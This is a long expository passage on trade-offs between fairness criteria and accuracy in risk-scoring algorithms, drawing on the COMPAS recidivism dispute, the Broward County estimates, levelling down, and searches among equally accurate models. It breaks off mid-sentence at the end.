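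The exact square law depends on the even spread of risks. Zeng and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds more generally. When a criterion compares rates by subtraction, as demographic parity and equal opportunity usually do, the curve relating the remaining gap to the lowest possible error rate is convex. Each equal step towards parity therefore raises the lowest possible error rate by at least as much as the one before, so closing half the gap adds at most half as much error as closing all of it. Menon and Williamson, who proved a similar result earlier, warn that it does not carry over to criteria based on the ratio of two rates, such as the "80% rule" of US employment regulators, which divides one group's selection rate by another's.

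The first steps toward closing the gap can lower accuracy as much as later ones. If a model can predict every outcome with certainty, it has no borderline cases, so each reversal turns a correct decision into an error. Menon and Williamson give an example of this kind in which the loss grows in a straight line, so closing half the gap loses half as much accuracy as closing all of it. How far an agency can close the gap with little loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on how many people are near the threshold.

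The loss from parity also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose the agency in the worked example considers a miss four times as bad, so c is 0.2. A common threshold of 0.2 flags 80% of A and 66.7% of B, a gap of only 13.3 points. Parity moves the thresholds to 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B and raises regret by about 0.0017, roughly a sixth of the 0.0104 increase at c = 0.5. (The 2.1-point loss of accuracy is twice 0.0104.) The groups, scores and criterion are the same in both cases. A study that measures the loss by accuracy alone would report the larger one, even if the agency it was meant to advise would set its threshold at 0.2.

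Parity leads to a smaller loss here when errors are given less weight, because of how the risks are distributed. The gap is largest, at 40 points, when c is 0.6, and shrinks as c moves away in either direction. Other populations would have their largest gap at other values of c.

### When the outcome and group membership go together

Menon and Williamson explain more generally what makes the loss large or small. They allow for models that are not given a person's group but whose other features may reveal it. Let g be the probability, given a person's features, that the person belongs to group A, and let w be A's share of the population. For demographic parity, the best rule flags a person when

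s > c + λ(g − w).

If an unconstrained rule would flag group A more often, the constrained rule is stricter with people whose features suggest that they belong to A. This increases regret by the average of |s − c| over the whole population, counting zero for everyone whose decision stays the same. In the worked example, decisions change for one person in six, and the risks of those people are on average 0.0625 from the threshold, so the loss is 0.0625/6 ≈ 0.0104.

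A fairness requirement lowers accuracy a lot when ranking people by their risk of the outcome gives much the same order as ranking them by how likely they are to belong to A. An accurate rule then flags mostly members of A, and closing the gap requires reversing many clear decisions. If the two rankings conflict, the accurate rule already flags a mixture of people, so the requirement lowers accuracy little or not at all.

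In one of their illustrations, a single feature x is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Everyone with x above 0 has the outcome, and everyone with x above t belongs to the group. When t is 0, the outcome and the group coincide exactly, so a rule that predicts the outcome perfectly flags the whole group and nobody else. Any rule with demographic parity is then right only half the time, a loss of 50 points. When t is 0.5, the perfect rule flags the whole group and also a third of everyone else. The cheapest way to reach parity is to stop flagging two-thirds of the group, which costs about 17 points. (Part of the reduction comes from the group being smaller.)

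To draw the frontier between fairness and accuracy, an agency must choose a fairness measure and decide how good or bad each outcome is. Wilms and Heitz show that if the rule may treat each group separately, the only other information the agency needs is the distribution of true risk in each group. The technique used to build the model does not affect the frontier. Wilms and Heitz suggest using the frontier in discrimination cases, where courts may ask whether an organisation could have met its goals with less inequality. A rule far from the frontier could be made fairer, more accurate or both.

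In practice nobody knows the true risks, so the frontier has to be estimated. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate it using only risk scores and group membership. They use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds for a given λ and another to estimate the error rate and the gap, then adjust λ until the gap is the size they want. They tested the method with imperfect scores from a simple model on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. None of the competing fair models had a lower error rate at the same level of fairness. But if the model that produced the scores did not use all the useful information, a better model could do better than the estimated limit.

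### The dispute over COMPAS

The most famous argument about unequal error rates concerns COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to US courts. It gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. It described an 18-year-old Black woman with juvenile misdemeanours who was arrested for taking a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions who was arrested for shoplifting. COMPAS gave her an 8 and him a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was serving eight years for another theft.

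Individual cases cannot show how a score treats whole groups, so ProPublica, the news organisation that published the story, obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend, and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table is calculated from its published counts.

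| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a score of 5 or more. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. (ProPublica describes the 63% and 59% as how often COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending. These figures are its precision, and its accuracy was slightly higher for both groups.)

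Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. The company's standard was predictive parity, or equal precision, which COMPAS nearly met. The two sides also argued about statistical details. ProPublica admitted in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that one analysis contained an error affecting four of 10,985 defendants, but said that removing them would not change the result.

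The two sides' central figures can both be right. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova's identity expresses this ratio as the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher recall for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher precision, which lowers the ratio.

A single threshold can easily produce unequal error rates. In the worked example, a common threshold gives false positive rates of 25% and 10.7%, even though the scores are the true risks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that such gaps can appear even when the groups have the same base rate. If everyone in one group has a risk of 30%, and risks in another are spread evenly from 0 to 60%, both base rates are 30%. A threshold of 50% flags nobody in the first group and one-sixth of the second. Unequal error rates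 therefore don't prove that an agency used different standards for different groups.

A common threshold also does not prove that the agency was fair. A court could use calibrated scores and still favour white defendants by ignoring information that distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest, much like the bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had done this on purpose, but carelessness could have the same effect.

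### What fairness would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to estimate the losses that three fairness criteria would cause. They studied 3,377 Black and white defendants and predicted who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model, without race as an input, rather than using COMPAS scores. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not improve the model.

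They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS had rated as medium or high risk. For each criterion, they found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime at that detention rate. They did this 100 times, each time fitting the model and thresholds to a random 70% of the data and measuring the results on the other 30%. The table gives the averages.

| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
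|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means a court using a single threshold would have released the person. The third criterion compares defendants with similar numbers of past convictions (0, 1–2, 3–4, or 5 or more). How much it lowers accuracy depends heavily on which factors the court treats as legitimate reasons for different treatment. If every factor counts as legitimate, the criterion does not restrict the court's decisions.

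The single threshold also has drawbacks. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who do not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

A 9% rise in violent crime may sound much worse than the loss of accuracy in the worked example because the two are on different scales. Suppose the court has 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 70 commit a violent crime. A 9% rise means about six more people do. Because the court still detains 300 people, each additional person wrongly released means one more wrongly detained, so the court makes about 13 more errors. The same change that raises violent crime by 9% therefore lowers accuracy by only about 1.3 points.

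Group-specific thresholds also treat equally risky people differently. To satisfy these criteria, the court would have to release some Black defendants while detaining equally risky white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that US courts would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to such a policy. They count this in favour of a single threshold for everyone, but leave the choice to policymakers. They also suggest ways to reduce the harm without different thresholds, such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people from every group or replacing jail with community supervision.

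### How far the estimates can be trusted

The estimates use arrests to measure violent crime, and arrests may not reflect offending equally well in each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it matters less for serious violence than for minor offences. They cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violence is similar to that of the offenders victims describe.

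A court that detained 10% or 50% of defendants would also have different thresholds and a different gap to close, just as the agency in the worked example did when the weight it gave to errors changed. Fixing the detention rate adds a second constraint. By the same reasoning about sets, a court free to choose how many people to detain could do at least as well by its own objective, which counts the burden of detention as well as crime. It might accept more crime in return for fewer detentions.

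The results also come from one county. Averaging over 100 random splits makes them depend less on how the researchers divided the data, but it cannot correct for anything unusual about the 3,377 people, who are the same in every split. The paper gives no margin of error for the three estimated rises, so the difference between 9% and 7% deserves little weight.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in the two-year data files. ProPublica should have left out everyone whom COMPAS had scored less than two years before the records ended in April 2016, but it left out only those who had not reoffended. The main file therefore included 998 too many reoffenders, about 40% more than it should have. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

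The correction barely affects the original accusation. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that the false negative rate and accuracy hardly change. Precision, the share of people with a score of 5 or more who reoffended, changes more because it depends on the base rate. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the lower reoffending rate reduces precision from 61% to about 52%.

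The file on violent crime has the same fault, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues' sample of 3,377 matches the number of Black and white defendants in it. The violent reoffending rate behind their Broward County estimates is therefore too high, and so are the risk scores from the model they trained on this data. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, the model still ranks defendants in much the same order, and correcting the fault should change the estimated rises of 9%, 7% and 4% less than it changes the reoffending rate. Each percentage would represent fewer additional violent crimes.

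## How information about each group shapes the trade-off

The Broward County estimates take the court's information about each defendant as given. Different records would change the court's frontier, because the loss from a fairness requirement depends on how well the features predict the outcome in each group. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) worked out how the loss depends on the features. They measure fairness by the gap between two groups' error rates, where a smaller gap is fairer.

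### Plotting one group's errors against the other's

We can plot every decision rule as a point, with group A's error rate on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical. The two rates are equal on the diagonal. Choosing at random between two rules gives a point on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. Three of these points matter most: the one with the lowest error rate for A, the one with the lowest for B, and the one where the two rates are closest.

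In this model, one rule beats another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap between them is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The frontier consists of the rules that no other rule beats. People may want the fewest errors overall, the lowest possible value for the higher error rate (the aim of worst-group training), or equal error rates. They may choose different rules, but all of these will be on the frontier.

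The shape of the trade-off depends on which group has the lower error rate under each group's best rule. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error rate under both rules.

Suppose a test gives each person a low, middle or high score, and a third of each group gets each score. The table shows the share of people with the outcome at each score, for group A and for two versions of group B.

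| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Group B, clear test | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Group B, noisy test | 30% | 40% | 70% |

The next table gives the error rates of rules that use only the score, with A first and B second.

| Rule | Clear test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| Best for A: flag middle and high scores | 16.7%, 30.0% | 16.7%, 40.0% |
| Best for B: flag high scores only | 30.0%, 16.7% | 30.0%, 33.3% |
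| Equal error rates, as low as possible | 23.3%, 23.3% | 36.7%, 36.7% |

The clear test is group-balanced. The best decision differs between the groups only for people with middle scores, and flagging half of those people at random gives both groups an error rate of 23.3%. Moving from flagging all or none of them towards flagging half helps one group and harms the other. Raising both error rates above 23.3% could not make them any more equal.

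The noisy test is group-skewed, since A has the lower error rate under both rules. Even the rule that gives B its lowest possible error rate leaves a gap of 3.3 points, so the agency can close the gap only by making mistakes that raise A's error rate more than B's. It can do this by leaving out a random quarter of the people with high scores, which raises A's error rate by 6.7 points and B's by 3.3, because a high score is a more reliable sign of the outcome in A.

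Liang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best point to the other's, and every move along it raises accuracy for one group and lowers it for the other. With skewed inputs, the frontier can continue beyond the worse-off group's best point towards the fairest point, where accuracy falls for both groups while the gap between them narrows. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), concludes that lowering accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means that someone with preferences the model allows could choose to do this, not that anyone should have those preferences.

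Inputs can be skewed when features have the same meaning in both groups but the data are noisier for one, as when a hospital keeps better records on rich patients than on poor ones. If the features relate to the outcome differently in each group but predict it equally well, the inputs are balanced. In a third case, knowing a person's group adds nothing to a prediction based on the other features. The same rule is then best for both groups. Unless their error rates are already equal, a rule that ignores group membership can narrow the gap only by making both groups worse off. This may be roughly true of Broward County, where adding race did not improve the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained.

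### Using group membership

If the agency may use a different rule for each group, it can choose the best rule for each. With the clear test, both error rates fall to 16.7%, and the trade-off disappears. With the noisy test, the error rates fall to 16.7% for A and 33.3% for B.

B then has its lowest possible error rate, so the agency can narrow the remaining gap only by making more mistakes about A. It could raise A's error rate to match B's 33.3%. That is unattractive, but both groups would still be better off than under the fairest rule that ignored group membership, which would give each an error rate of 36.7%. Liang and colleagues show that when group membership is available, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error rate everywhere on the frontier, and only the better-off group's rate varies. Each point added to A's error rate takes a point off the gap, so adding one is worthwhile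 only to someone who considers a point of inequality worse than a point of error for A.

An agency that controls the decision rule can always ignore group membership, so permission to use it cannot make the frontier worse. Under a mild condition, banning its use makes the outcome strictly worse for everyone, whatever their preferences between fairness and accuracy, if and only if each group has a strictly lower error rate than the other under the rule that is best for it. The clear test meets this requirement. Without group membership, every point the agency could reach gives both groups an error rate above 16.7%.

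With the noisy test, most people would still lose from a ban on using group membership. But someone whose favourite result is error rates of 30% for A and 33.3% for B would lose nothing, because group membership cannot reduce B's error rate below 33.3%, and using it to reduce A's would widen the gap.

### When a regulator controls only the inputs

The party that cares about fairness often does not build the model. A bank may want accurate lending decisions, while its regulator also wants similar error rates between groups. The regulator can still limit what information the bank's model uses by banning a feature, reporting it in broad bands or adding random noise to it. In 1997, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, did something similar when they grouped applicants' LSAT scores into intervals before passing them to the law school's admissions committee.

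This indirect control can be strong. The regulator could, in principle, reduce all the data on an applicant to a single recommendation to lend or refuse. A bank that cares only about accuracy will follow the recommendations if they are at least as accurate as its decisions would be without any data. The regulator can therefore obtain any result on the frontier that the bank prefers to deciding without data.

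A ban can make sense in this setting. Liang and colleagues give an example in which half of each group has the outcome, and a test predicts it perfectly in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. A firm that wants accuracy would use the test, which reduces the error rate from 50% in both groups to 0% in the first and 40% in the second. A regulator who cares about equality above all would ban the test, even though it lowers the error rate in both groups.

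If the regulator could use group membership, it could add noise to the first group's results until their error rate matched the other group's 40%. Both groups would still do better than under the ban. More generally, when group membership is available, banning any other feature that matters for decisions in both groups is a mistake for every regulator in the model.

Liang and colleagues apply this to university admissions. Since the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, a university that cares strongly about fairness may have a new reason to drop test scores. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the limited number of places and unequal access to testing, both of which matter a great deal in admissions. Adding noise to one group's scores would also treat applicants differently by group, even if the model that received the scores had no access to group membership,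 and the paper leaves open how the law should view that.

### Levelling down

The noisy test reaches equal error rates at 36.7% by harming both groups. Philosophers call a change "levelling down" when it increases equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods do this, either by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. They blame the habit of defining fairness only as equality between groups. They propose to "level up" instead by setting a minimum standard for each group, such as a minimum recall.

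A minimum standard avoids harming one group to match another, but meeting it can increase other errors. With the noisy test, flagging only high scores gives B a recall of 50%. An agency could raise this to 79% by flagging middle scores too, but B's false positive rate would rise from 19% to 56%, and its overall error rate from 33.3% to 40%. Whether B is better off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

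Some of the evidence that levelling down happens in practice comes from medicine. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared nine fairness methods on models that detect disease in X-rays. The methods that made performance equal across groups did so by making it worse for every group. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) also warns that fairness techniques can degrade models that predict hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions.

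Results like these have two possible explanations. The inputs may be skewed, in which case equality may require some loss for both groups, or the method may be poor, and a better one could have reached the same gap with fewer errors. An experiment that shows only a drop in every group's performance is consistent with both explanations. If the inputs are the cause, people have to decide whether equality is worth the loss, but nobody has a reason to accept a loss that a better method would avoid.

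One defence of equal error rates, from Hardt and his co-authors, is that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve them. A bank must make more mistakes about the customers it understands best until it understands the others, so it will want to collect better data. This argument is good when the decision-maker bears the burden and can reduce it. It is weaker for a hospital, where patients bear much of the harm from worse diagnoses while the data improve.

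Another reply is that equality matters in itself, even if it leaves everyone somewhat worse off. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of participants chose to divide money in ways that were more equal but left someone worse off and nobody better off. That shows the preference is not rare, though people may be less willing to accept missed cancers than smaller payments.

They also note that some doctors want to remove race from clinical prediction tools, even though these doctors accept that including it improves predictions for both groups. A strong concern for equal error rates could explain this position if the inputs are skewed, but not if they are balanced, because another rule would then be more accurate with error rates at least as equal. The doctors may have other reasons, such as not wanting medicine to treat race as a biological category, which a comparison of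 error rates does not capture.

### Better data instead of a constraint

The dispute over levelling down assumes that the data are fixed. If the agency replaced the noisy test with the clear one, the lowest equal error rate would fall from 36.7% to 23.3%, and neither group would have to be made worse off to help the other.

Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag made the case for this approach in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). They separated each group's error into three parts, each with its own remedy:

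- Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible rule using the available features. Only better features can reduce it.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from a type of model too simple to represent the true pattern. A more flexible model can reduce it.
- Variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. More data can reduce it.

Any of these can produce the same gap in error rates. Chen and her colleagues studied predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book review ratings, and found that collecting data could often reduce the gap without lowering accuracy. They also fitted curves showing how each group's error fell as the training data grew, so that a developer could estimate how much more data would help.

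Suppose a model trained on 1,000 cases from group B has an error rate of 26% for that group. Noise accounts for 20 points, and variance accounts for the other 6 and halves each time the sample size quadruples. The error rate would be 23% with 4,000 cases and 21.5% with 16,000, but it would never fall below 20%. If group A's error rate is 15%, more data about B can reduce the gap from 11 points to just over 5. Closing the rest would take better features or a worse model for A.

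Adding data from a different source can also make a model worse. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), Shen, Raji and Chen found that combining health data from different sources sometimes lowered overall accuracy and performance for the worst-off group. A hospital with few records of one group might add records from another hospital, but those patients may differ in ways that matter for the prediction.

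A new feature can make predictions more accurate but less fair. Developers can ignore a feature, so having one more cannot worsen the best achievable results. But a developer who cares only about accuracy will use it even if it is informative mainly about the group whose outcomes were already easier to predict. In the example of the test that was perfect for one group, both groups' error rates fell, but a gap of 40 points appeared where there had been none. Better features are most likely to improve both accuracy and fairness when they are informative about the group with the higher error rate. Extra data also cannot make up for a badly chosen outcome, such as predicting spending in place of illness.

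### Testing whether an algorithm is on the frontier

An agency has to use a sample to find out whether its inputs are skewed, or whether its algorithm could be both fairer and more accurate. Liang and colleagues did this for two health datasets. They trained a separate model to minimise each group's errors, measured both groups' error rates under each model on data held back from training, and tested whether the pattern could be due to chance.

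The first dataset, which Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study of the hospital algorithm, covers 48,784 patients. The task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic conditions the following year. The rule that was best for Black patients had an error rate of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. The rule that was best for white patients had error rates of 4.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The inputs are therefore skewed towards white patients, and the statistical evidence for this is very strong (median p-value below 0.0001).

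This skew may be weaker evidence about the quality of the data than it seems. Predicting that nobody would be so ill gives error rates of about 6% for Black patients and 2% for white patients, because more Black patients were that ill. Much of the gap therefore reflects different base rates and the choice to count a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone who considered a miss much worse would need to repeat the test with misses weighted more heavily.

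The second dataset had 101,766 records of care for people with diabetes, and the task was to predict hospital readmission. Women and men had error rates of about 39% under either group's best rule. The statistical test supported the conclusion that the two rates were within one percentage point of each other, though more weakly for flexible models than for linear ones. Fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted in this dataset. In both datasets, allowing a separate rule for each group did little for people who cared only about total errors or who put equality first, but it helped those whose priorities fell in between.

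Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed a method for estimating the frontier that relies on the region of achievable error rates being convex. For any weights on the two groups' errors, one can estimate the rule with the lowest weighted total. That total defines a straight line that the region touches but does not cross, and repeating this for all weights traces the region's edge. They also derived how far sampling error is likely to move the estimated edge from the true one. This distance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

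One of their tests of a ban on using group membership multiplies the gap between A's and B's error rates at A's best point by the same gap at B's best point. If each group does better under its own best rule, one gap is negative and the other positive, so the product is negative. In the example, the gaps are −13.3 and 13.3 points for the clear test, which gives a negative product, and −23.3 and −3.3 points for the noisy test, which gives a positive one. An estimate far enough below zero shows that the ban hurts everyone in the model. A weaker result does not show that the ban is harmless, because the sample may be too small.

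Another test checks whether an existing algorithm could be improved. It compares the achievable region with the set of all pairs of error rates that are no higher for either group and no further apart than the algorithm's. If the algorithm is on the frontier, a straight line can separate the two sets, so if no such line exists, some achievable rule is better.

Liu and Molinari suggest this test for the kind of discrimination case that Wilms and Heitz had in mind. Under US employment law, someone challenging a practice that an employer has justified as a business necessity can still win by showing that a less unequal alternative would also meet the employer's need. The test measures that need only by accuracy for each group, so an employer could object that an alternative is too expensive or too slow. Failing to find an improvement is weak evidence that none exists, as with the test of a ban.

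Liu and Molinari applied their approach to algorithms used in hospital care management and found alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate. One possible reason is that a tool trained to predict spending need not be near the frontier for predicting illness. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari, 2025), a later version of the paper, uses an estimator designed so that small errors in the underlying machine-learning predictions have little effect on the estimated frontier.

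### The cost of hiding group membership

Many organisations cannot use group membership when they make decisions, even if their historical data record it. US law, for example, prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race or sex. In the worked example, hiding group membership raises the lowest equal error rate from 33.3% to 36.7% with the noisy test, and from 16.7% to 23.3% with the clear one. The loss is smaller if other features reveal a person's group. Liang and colleagues cite research in which people's purchases identified their gender almost perfectly. With such data, a formal ban on using gender would reduce a model's accuracy only slightly, but it would also do little to stop the model from treating men and women differently.

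Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study how hiding group membership disadvantages a developer with limited data. They require a guarantee that, with high probability, the gap between groups will not exceed a chosen limit when the model is used on new people. To meet this requirement, the developer has to aim for a gap below the limit, to allow for sampling error. Suppose each group in the data includes 400 people with the outcome, and recall is 80% in both groups. The measured gap in recall then has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. To be about 95% confident that the true gap is under 10 points, the developer needs a measured gap of about 5 points or less.

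Hou and Zhang's method starts with any trained model and adjusts its decisions to meet the fairness limit. As in Menon and Williamson's rule, a model that is not given a person's group has to rely on the probability that the person belongs to each group. The developer has to estimate those probabilities too, and errors in them produce extra wrong decisions. Hou and Zhang prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can make this extra error shrink faster than theirs as the data grow. If the fairness limit is very strict, the extra error may not shrink towards zero, and the model may be of no practical use. The developer could then accept a looser limit or collect more data, but either way would need records of group membership to check the gap between the two groups.

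## Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer who is not allowed to use group membership to make decisions may still be able to use it to compare finished models. If two models are equally accurate and one has a smaller gap between groups, the developer can choose that one, and the model can then score people without using their group membership.

Most prediction problems have more than one good model, so developers can often choose among equally accurate ones. Researchers call this situation model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

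### The set of good models

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, by Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova, starts from a benchmark, such as the model a bank already uses. A model f belongs to the set of good models if its average loss L satisfies

L(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × L(benchmark),

where δ is the margin. Other researchers add a fixed amount to the lowest loss instead, so a margin of "1%" can mean two things. If the benchmark is wrong about 20% of people, a 1% relative margin allows an error rate of 20.2%, and a margin of one percentage point allows 21%.

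These sets are large partly because data are limited. Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 2,000 people, and the models give different predictions for 10% of them. The difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish models whose true accuracy differs by one point. Correlated features are another reason. Income and home value carry much of the same information, so a model that relies on one may predict defaults about as well as a model that relies on the other, yet approve different people. Many training methods also involve chance, so changing the random seed can change the model.

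Developers also create different models by varying which features they include, how they fill in missing values and how complex they make the model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers already try many combinations of these choices to find the most accurate model. They could record the gap between groups for each model at the same time.

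In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Half of each group would repay, and the bank approves the people it flags.

| | Model 1, men | Model 1, women | Model 2, men | Model 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved, would default | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would repay | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would default | 35 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

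Both models are 80% accurate and make 20 errors of each kind, so they have the same regret however the bank weighs the two kinds. But model 1 approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while model 2 approves 50% of each. Switching models would change the decision for at least 20 of the 200 applicants.

In principle, a model that makes mistakes could distribute the same number of mistakes differently. Black and colleagues therefore conclude that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". But a developer can only use models that the features support. When risks vary continuously and a model already applies the best common threshold to the true risks, every rule with a smaller gap between groups is slightly less accurate.

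The claim is more convincing if "equally accurate" allows a small margin, because the first steps towards parity usually reduce accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example with evenly spread risks, giving up one point of accuracy would reduce the gap in flagging rates from 33 points to about 10, if the agency could set a separate threshold for each group. Real models also fall short of the best possible rule, which leaves room to reduce disparity without losing accuracy. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a model with few errors leaves less room to reduce a large disparity.

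### Searching for the fairest model

Coston and her colleagues set a limit on loss and minimise the gap within it, rather than the other way round. This suits a bank that knows how many extra defaults it can afford but not what gap in scores would be fair.

Their algorithm works with the sum

gap(f) + λ × [L(f) − limit],

where λ is a penalty for exceeding the loss limit. It trains a model to make this sum small, raises λ if the loss is over the limit, lowers λ if there is room to spare, and repeats. The result is a random mixture of models, which a further step reduces to at most two. Searching for the largest gap as well shows an auditor the whole range that good models could produce.

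They used this method to audit COMPAS. The candidates were simple models that used only age and number of past offences, and whose loss on the training data was at most 1% above that of COMPAS. The table shows the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, measured on data held back from training.

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap found | Largest gap found | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
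| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any model in the set on all three measures. The court could therefore have had a much smaller gap with almost the same loss. However, even the fairest models in the set gave Black defendants higher scores on average among people with the same outcome, so allowing this small amount of extra loss was not enough to remove those gaps. The audit covers only models based on two features, and the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

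Coston and her colleagues also studied 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their method kept AUC comparable to the benchmark's while reducing the difference in predicted default risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, so they simulated the outcomes to test the models on all applicants. Testing on funded applicants alone made the differences look smaller than they were.

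Later methods often use mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It suits scoring systems that add a few points for each risk factor. The software also calculates a limit on how much better any other solution could be, so a developer can tell when more searching cannot help much.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, applied this approach to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They wanted to minimise the largest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Comparing every pair of groups would have required many constraints, so they tracked only the highest and lowest group rates for each type of error. They turned the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm that labelled 17,542 releases from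 prison. A person counted as reoffending if they returned to prison within five years to serve a new sentence.

### Whether the smaller gap lasts

Singh and Castillo trained their models mainly on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. In the training data, their ordinary scoring models had an average gap of 30 points between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates. On the 2019 releases, the same models had a gap of 2.5 points, before any search for fairer ones. Their gap in false negative rates fell from 16 points to 6.

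The search allowed a margin of 0.01 in the training loss, and the fairest model it found had a largest gap of about 5 points on the 2019 data. This is a good result, but the ordinary models already had small gaps on that data, so it is hard to credit the search. A gap measured on one set of people also may not reliably predict the gap on another.

A chosen model's gap between groups can also be larger on new data than in the test used to choose it. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on 400 people from each group, and every model has a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates. If about half of each group is approved, each measured gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With independent errors, the smallest measured gap would be only about 1 point, although no model is fairer than the rest. Models tested on the same people share much of their error, which weakens this effect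 but doesn't remove it. Developers should therefore choose a model on one sample and measure its gap on another. Black and colleagues recommend testing gaps as rigorously as accuracy.

Finding the best model can also take too much computing. Developers can list every good model of some simple types, such as small decision trees, but this is generally infeasible. Singh and Castillo ran their software for up to four hours on each ordinary model and up to two hours on each fairness search, and it never proved that it had found the best answer. Most of the improvement in the ordinary models came within the first 30 minutes.

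A developer rarely needs the fairest possible model, though. If candidate models' true gaps were spread evenly from 5 to 15 points and could be measured exactly, the smallest gap among 9 random candidates would average 6 points, and the smallest among 99 would average 5.1. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) responds to the worry that a search could go on forever by offering a formal way to decide when a firm has searched enough.

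### When good models disagree about a person

Model multiplicity makes it possible to reduce gaps between groups, but it also creates a problem for individuals. If a bank could equally well have used model 1 or model 2 from the example, an applicant whom only one of them would approve may reasonably ask why the bank chose the model it did.

How often this happens depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes fall evenly across people. For a large number of models that are each wrong about a share L of people, average agreement between pairs could be as low as about

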